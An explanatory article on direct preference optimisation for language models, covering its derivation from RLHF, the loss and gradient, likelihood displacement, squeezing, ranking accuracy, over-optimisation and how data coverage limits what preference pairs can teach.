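# Limits of direct preference optimisation and how preference-label quality bounds its gains

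## What is direct preference optimisation, and what does it learn from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one of them as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a single loss function of the kind used to train classifiers. Unlike earlier methods, DPO needs neither a separate model to score responses nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University published it in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In DPO's usual form, the comparisons are fixed before training begins, so the model's gains can come only from those texts, their labels and the abilities it already had.

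### Language models and learning from comparisons

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model is a probability distribution over responses, called a policy, and any training moves probability from some responses to others. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which is usually very small, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, a 100-token response in which every token has probability one half has a log-probability of about −69.

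Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but won't necessarily answer a question well. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses written by people or by other models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added two more stages, giving the pipeline that DPO later shortened. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations for the SFT stage (about 13,000 training prompts) and then rank alternative model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the last stage, the language model trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores for its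 responses. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Comparisons have a practical attraction. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. But a comparison is not a score, and a reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that each response has a single score $r$, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

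$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The derivation of DPO uses this fact. The model also implies that preferences are not circular, though Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences sometimes are. Developers fit a reward model to give high probability to the recorded choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the data.

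The reinforcement learning stage then samples responses from the language model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, since a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift away from such text. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

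$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average, over responses the new model produces, of the log of how much more likely each response has become. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. A setting called beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly training penalises each unit of divergence.

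### The derivation in four steps

DPO starts from exactly this objective, reward minus penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second step solves it on paper. Dividing by $-\beta$ and folding the reward into the reference distribution turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big], \qquad q(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

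Here $q$ is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not sum to one, so call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, and so the optimal policy must be the rescaled distribution itself:

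$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one of them scores a point higher. The optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Earlier work already had this formula, but it is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The third step turns the equation round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

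$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The expression still contains the intractable $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. In the fourth step, we substitute the expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term cancels.

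So the probability of a human choice now depends on nothing except the two models' probabilities for the two texts. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and fitting it to the recorded choices as one would fit a reward model, yields the DPO loss. Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

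The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It equals beta times the log ratio, which is the log of the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, this form can represent every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and affects neither preferences nor the optimal policy.

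DPO's equivalence with RLHF concerns only the optimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, for the two methods to share an optimum, the loss must cover the whole population of comparisons rather than a finite sample, and the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The methods differ during training. PPO applies the KL penalty to fresh samples at every step, whereas in DPO, according to Raheja and Pochhi, the constraint holds only at the optimal solution.

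### The loss and gradient for one pair

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, for every pair.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected response starts out more likely. After some training, the values are −40 and −46. The log ratios are then +2 and −8, so the chosen response has become about seven times as likely and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8 and the margin is 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −45 and −51, which would make both responses less likely than under the reference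 model.

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the minus sign in front turns the last bracket into an instruction to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. For the pair above, the weight was 0.5 at the start and has dropped to 0.27. A pair on which the model is wrong by one point gets 0.73, and one with a margin of 5 gets less than 0.01 and has almost stopped influencing training. The weight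 is more than a refinement, because when Rafailov and colleagues removed it the model could degenerate. The leading $\beta$ scales the whole step.

Beta's larger effect is on where training ends up, and a small beta lets the model move far from the reference model even when the preference is moderate. Suppose people prefer the chosen response four times out of five, and the data contain enough judgements of this same pair to show it. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that margin takes a gap of 13.9 between the log ratios, so the odds between the two responses shift by a factor of about a million from the reference model's odds. With $\beta = 0.5$, they shift by a factor of 16.

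Values of beta are comparable only between versions of the loss that count tokens in the same way. The standard loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trains Olmo 2 with a variant that divides each log ratio by the length of the response, and sets beta to 5. For a 400-token response, this gives each token's log ratio a weight of 0.0125, compared with 0.1 in the original setting, so the nominally larger beta keeps the model less close to the reference model.

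The first tests of DPO used models with at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the best-known test, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO's won 57% at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

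### Where the pairs come from

In the original procedure, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and ask people which they prefer. Developers often reuse a public dataset instead. One of the datasets in the original experiments, released by the AI company Anthropic, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unidentified language model. No matching SFT model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

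In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn 2023, and that it then spread quickly through models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. He adds that most DPO today uses labels from a strong language model rather than from humans.

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with all its training data, is a good example of current practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its later training as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, in which programs or a judge model score the responses. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team labelled the DPO pairs by which model wrote each response, without judging individual pairs. It took the chosen response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one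 from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, because it assumed the larger model would usually do better.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the pairs for the version without long reasoning into 125,000 made by the same rule, 125,000 in which the language model GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 drawn from longer conversations.

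Lambert lists SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the other models trained with DPO or close variants of it in 2025. DPO remains a standard stage in research pipelines in 2026. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, trains Olmo 3 models with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. It is less clear how the largest companies regard DPO. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

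### What a pair records and what it omits

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a one-bit label that marks which response is preferred. All the labels for the 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs just described would fit into about 32 kilobytes. Nearly everything else a model can learn from the data has to come from the responses themselves.

A preference pair doesn't include the reason for the choice. For example, the chosen response to a medication question might give the right dose in a bulleted list, while the rejected one gives a wrong dose in a paragraph. The label fits a preference for correct doses and a preference for bullet points equally well. DPO can't tell them apart from this pair alone, because the gradient raises the log-probability of the whole chosen text, including the bullets, and lowers that of the whole rejected text. Only other pairs, in which accuracy and layout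 don't vary together, can separate the two explanations.

Preference labels also usually omit how strong the preference was. An obvious choice and a near coin toss are recorded in the same way. Azar and colleagues treat each label as a single random draw. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, the label favours it with probability 0.8, but the dataset records only the outcome. When a pair has only one label, the recorded preference is 100%, and the pair's loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. In theory, the best policy therefore gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of beta. In practice, training doesn't reach this extreme because other pairs affect the same weights and developers stop early. Some datasets do record strength, and Lambert describes a variant called offset DPO that uses it to require a wider margin for stronger preferences.

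Finally, a preference pair contains no judgement of any third response. In RLHF, the reward model can score any new response the language model produces, though not always reliably. DPO computes its loss only from the two fixed responses in each pair, so an excellent answer that appears in no pair is never evaluated. Training still changes that answer's probability, because all responses share the same weights and their probabilities must sum to one, but no label indicates whether it should rise or fall.

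Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss that leave this arrangement in place. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from the same paper by Azar and colleagues, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that steers the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed value, so that the gap does not grow without limit. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduces simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which needs no reference model because it uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. It also requires the chosen response to lead by a minimum margin. All three methods can run on the same kind of static data as DPO, and Lambert judges that the choice among such algorithms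 matters far less than the base model and the data.

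## What does the training loss leave uncontrolled?

The DPO loss depends on the two responses in a pair only through the margin, which grows if the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. The margin also grows if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the loss is the same for a given margin whichever of these changes produced it.

Suppose beta is 0.1, and the log-probabilities start at −40 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one. After training, they are −45 and −67. The log ratios are then −5 and −25, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5, and the margin is 2.0. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, and the pair counts as a success in training accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. Yet the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before training. If the log-probabilities had ended at −35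 and −57, the loss would be the same, but the chosen response would be about 150 times more likely than before training.

DPO training often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as it reduces the loss as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model.

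A fall isn't always a fault, and there is a simple reason to expect one. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the average log ratio over such samples is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

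$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The average change in log-probability of the reference model's own outputs is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the model changes. To the extent that the chosen responses resemble those outputs, they also lose log-probability on average, however the model changes. Whether this does any harm depends on which responses gain probability.

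### Where the lost probability goes

Any probability that the two responses in a pair lose goes to other responses, including ones that appear nowhere in the data. Which responses gain depends partly on the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. A training step that pushes one token down lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so tokens that were already likely gain most.

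If four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, a single step of size 1 that pushes down the last one changes them to roughly 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The leading token gains about ten percentage points, nearly all of them from the two middle tokens, which training never penalised. If the chosen response uses the 20% token, it loses probability too, unless DPO's upward push is strong enough to compensate.

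Researchers call this the squeezing effect. In the Pythia-410M runs of *Gradient-Gated DPO*, probability concentrated on outputs the model already favoured, while responses that were already unlikely became disproportionately less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the updates against rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes an optimisation method that damps movement in those directions.

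### Pairs that are too much alike

Squeezing explains why likely responses gain probability, but not why a model might move towards the opposite of what its trainers wanted. Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very simple setting, using prompts that contain a statement and call for a one-word reply of agreement or disagreement. They first trained each model to give the chosen word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

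Pairs of opposites gave a different result. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "Yes" over "No" also made "Yes" much less likely, but the responses that gained probability were variants of "Yes", with a leading space or a lowercase first letter. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign in such cases, and catastrophic when clearly worse responses gain probability. Researchers had earlier attributed the effect to limited model capacity or the interaction of many examples and tokens, but neither is necessary, since it appears with one prompt and one-word answers.

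The cause lies in how models represent words. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector and scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of that vector with the token's own. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out, and the score also rises for any other token whose vector points in a similar direction to the difference.

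In a one-dimensional example, words lie on a scale from refusal to assent, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so the text's vector moves 0.5 towards assent. Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5, which is −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.25, as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training also adjusts the word vectors, but the same cancellation occurs.

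For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{h}^+_k$ and $\mathbf{h}^-_k$ be the model's internal vectors just before the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k,\; \sum_k \mathbf{h}^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k \mathbf{h}^+_k \Big\|^2$$

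The score is high when the chosen and rejected responses look similar to the model. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two responses, a measure from earlier work, did not predict the falls.

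The most worrying result is that DPO meant only to teach models to refuse harmful requests can make them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two responses to each harmful prompt, and labelled refusals as better. As a result, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and most pairs compared similar responses, such as "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

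The damage came from how the loss used the comparisons, not from bad labels in the ordinary sense, since it can be reasonable to prefer one refusal to another. Razin and colleagues also found that training only on pairs of harmful answers lowered refusal rates. They don't argue that this happens everywhere, and they note that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often benign. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses to a problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct solution will probably go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics and reasoning.

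### Holding the chosen response in place

An obvious repair is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed this early on, in *Smaug* (2024), under the name DPO-Positive. Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

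The extra term is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. In the example at the start of this section, $\rho_w$ was −5 and $\rho_l$ was −25. With $\lambda = 5$, the bracket comes to 20 − 25 = −5 and the loss is 0.97, well above its starting value of 0.69, so lowering the two likelihoods by these amounts no longer reduces the loss. Other methods add an ordinary SFT term on the chosen response for much the same purpose.

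These repairs give developers another setting to tune and tie the model more closely to the particular texts in the data, so the quality of those texts matters more. Penalising every fall in a chosen response's probability may also block useful changes. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, output quality at first improved as the probability of chosen responses fell, and declined only after it had fallen past a certain point.

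Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that anchoring the chosen response doesn't protect everything else. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with an SFT term, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. The probability of the chosen responses barely changed. At least 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million.

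Yuan then tested three tasks. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0% at extracting fields from a filing, from 98.8% to 95.2% at writing structured tool calls, and from 93.8% to 63.6% at sorting queries into five categories. The preference data had no examples of sorting, but it had none of extraction either, so missing examples can't fully explain the large drop in sorting accuracy. Yuan suspects that the terse category labels conflicted with the wordy answers that most of the pairs favoured. The study had no comparison run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether the damage came from lowering the probability of rejected responses, from the SFT term or from the two together.

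Other losses target displacement directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four passes through the data. Under ordinary DPO, 99.63% of the responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. Under a modified loss, which raises the effective beta for a response as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%. This is good evidence that a different loss can change the dynamics, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is better. Results for DPO variants give reason for doubt. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

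### Rankings that training seldom corrects

Models trained with DPO often fail to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% after adjusting for length. A model that optimised the DPO objective perfectly on true human preferences would typically have scored 98% or 99%.

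Ranking accuracy is easy to confuse with the training accuracy that DPO software reports. Training accuracy checks whether the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since training began. Ranking accuracy checks whether it is now ahead. If the rejected response started with a log-probability $c$ higher than the chosen one, the chosen response overtakes it only when the margin exceeds $\beta c$, which means that the loss for the pair must fall below

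$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a head start of 4, the loss has to fall to 0.51, which is easy. With a head start of 50, it has to fall below 0.007. Long answers can easily have a head start that large, since between two 400-token responses it amounts to only an eighth of a nat per token. By the time the margin approaches the required $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

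Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues. In Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the held-out loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

This matters less for output quality than it may seem. Chen and colleagues don't propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can write good answers while badly ranking two texts it didn't write. The raw figure also penalises longer responses, which people often prefer. But in practice most pairs keep the order the reference model gave them, so DPO does not work by having the model absorb the dataset's ordering and then write accordingly.

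### Over-optimisation

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's own output to a baseline. The two rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) mapped this decline systematically. In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. It wasn't obvious that the same would happen with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They reused the Reddit summarisation test, again with GPT-4 as the judge, on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of beta. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then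 fell. In the runs with the loosest constraint, quality peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, a formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve climbs steeply at first, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. Models trained with IPO, which sets a fixed target for the gap, declined less than those trained with DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

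Across the DPO runs, the loss and training accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate, partly because many different models can reach the same loss. For example, if two responses to a prompt have each beaten the other once, the loss is equally low whether the model splits its probability evenly between them or gives nearly all of it to a third response that nobody has judged.

These experiments, like those of Chen and of Razin, date from 2024 and used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards. Larger models did better, which suggests that still larger ones might tolerate more training, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to check. Work from 2026 has found related problems in newer small models, but it doesn't establish how far those problems extend to the largest models.

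### Good metrics and poor behaviour

The simplest recent case, which involves no displacement, comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026). The paper describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. One attempt, on the first generation of the model, paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. Training accuracy reached about 100% and the margin reached 1.03, but the model refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts.

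The chosen refusals had in fact become much more likely. Their average implicit reward was +0.85, which at a beta of 0.1 means a roughly 5,000-fold increase in probability, while the harmful answers had become about six times less likely. But a text that starts out extremely improbable can become 5,000 times more likely and still almost never appear. A model writes one token at a time, so it must pick the first few tokens of a refusal before it can write the rest. If the opening of a harmful answer still has a probability of 90%, raising the opening of a refusal from 0.01% to 5% won't change the output of a model that always picks the likeliest token. DPO's metrics don't detect this because they score two complete texts supplied to the model, not replies it generates itself.

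Sixteen prompts is a small test, and a model with a true refusal rate of 10% or 15% could easily refuse none of them. Even so, 100% training accuracy would lead one to expect far more refusals. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with ordinary requests, later brought the second-generation model to a 97% refusal rate on 218 harmful prompts, so a model of this size and design could learn to refuse. Menezes and colleagues conclude that developers should never accept a good margin without reading what the model writes.

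A high margin on held-out pairs doesn't rule out worse performance on some queries. In Yuan's experiment the margin was almost the same on held-out pairs (6.98) as on training pairs (7.12), so the learned preference carried over to new examples. The model still lost 30 points on sorting queries. The margin also depends on the precision of the base model. Yuan trained with the base model compressed to 4-bit precision, and when the same trained weights ran on the uncompressed model, the margin on the training pairs was 2.95.

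The margin can rise even while a model loses ability. *Capability Traps in DPO*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports tests of three open models across many training settings. In one of them, logical ability fell sharply as the preference score rose. Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) appears to be an earlier version of the same study, though this is unconfirmed. It also covers three open models, tests arithmetic, logic, formatting and resistance to false statements, and has the same main result.

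Pollanen trained each 7-billion-parameter model at 13 values of beta. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the score on logic questions was −0.91. The logic test had only three questions, and Pollanen describes this model's logic scores as nearly flat across the settings, so the correlation reflects a consistent but small decline as the margin grew. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.27. Margins from different betas also aren't directly comparable, because the margin normally includes beta as a factor, and a run with a larger beta can therefore show a larger margin after a smaller change in the model.

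Both papers also report that damage from one training setting can persist after a switch to a gentler one. Pollanen treats a larger beta as more aggressive training, although in DPO's derivation a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. In Pollanen's test, Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 did worse on logic and formatting than the same model trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. However, the first version trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could explain the difference just as well as the higher beta.

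## What happens when good responses are missing from the data?

A preference label compares only the two responses in its pair, so what DPO can teach depends partly on coverage, which is how far the data includes the responses the model should produce or might produce. Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing, and both responses in the pair advise reinstalling it, one more politely than the other. The more polite response is labelled as better. No label shows that finding the bug would be better still or that deleting the user's files would be worse, because no response in the data does either.

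### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The data compare only A with B, and people prefer A four times out of five. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. Probabilities of 64%, 16% and 20% meet that condition, but so do 8%, 2% and 90%. More comparisons of A with B would estimate that ratio more precisely but would not determine C's probability.

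Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made from it by multiplying the probabilities of all the covered responses to a prompt by the same factor and spreading the remaining probability over the uncovered responses in any way. This doesn't hold for the RLHF objective, because it includes a reward and a penalty for whatever the model produces.

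### Do uncovered responses stay where they are?

Many policies may share the lowest loss, but training follows one path and ends at one of them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, therefore look at single training steps. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a high-reward response $y_h$ that lies outside the support of $\mathcal{D}_u$, the distribution that supplies the pairs before labelling. After a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss,

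$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \notin \mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{D}_u)$$

Taken literally, this means that DPO can never make a missing good answer more likely, however long training lasts.

The result depends on how the proof represents the model. Pan and colleagues treat each response's log ratio as a number that training can adjust independently, as in a lookup table with one row per response. The loss for a pair depends only on the rows for its two responses, so the gradient for every other row is zero.

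The proof leaves out the constraint that even a lookup table's probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 40%, and all uncovered responses together 50%. A training step raises the log score of the chosen response by 0.5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 18%, 27% and 55%. Every uncovered response, good or bad, has become about 10% more likely. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 independent responses, half of them absent from the data, and found that the absent ones gained probability on average during DPO. The theorem's claim of "no change" is therefore too strong even for a table, although training a table still can't favour a good uncovered response over a bad one.

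In a language model it can, because the same weights compute the probability of every response. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on one pair, the log-probability of any response $y$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \beta\, s\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rangle$$

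where $s$ is the weight between 0 and 1 from the DPO gradient. The inner product is positive if the weight changes that would make $y$ more likely resemble those that favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Kim, Bai and colleagues observed the effect after a single step on a single pair. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed.

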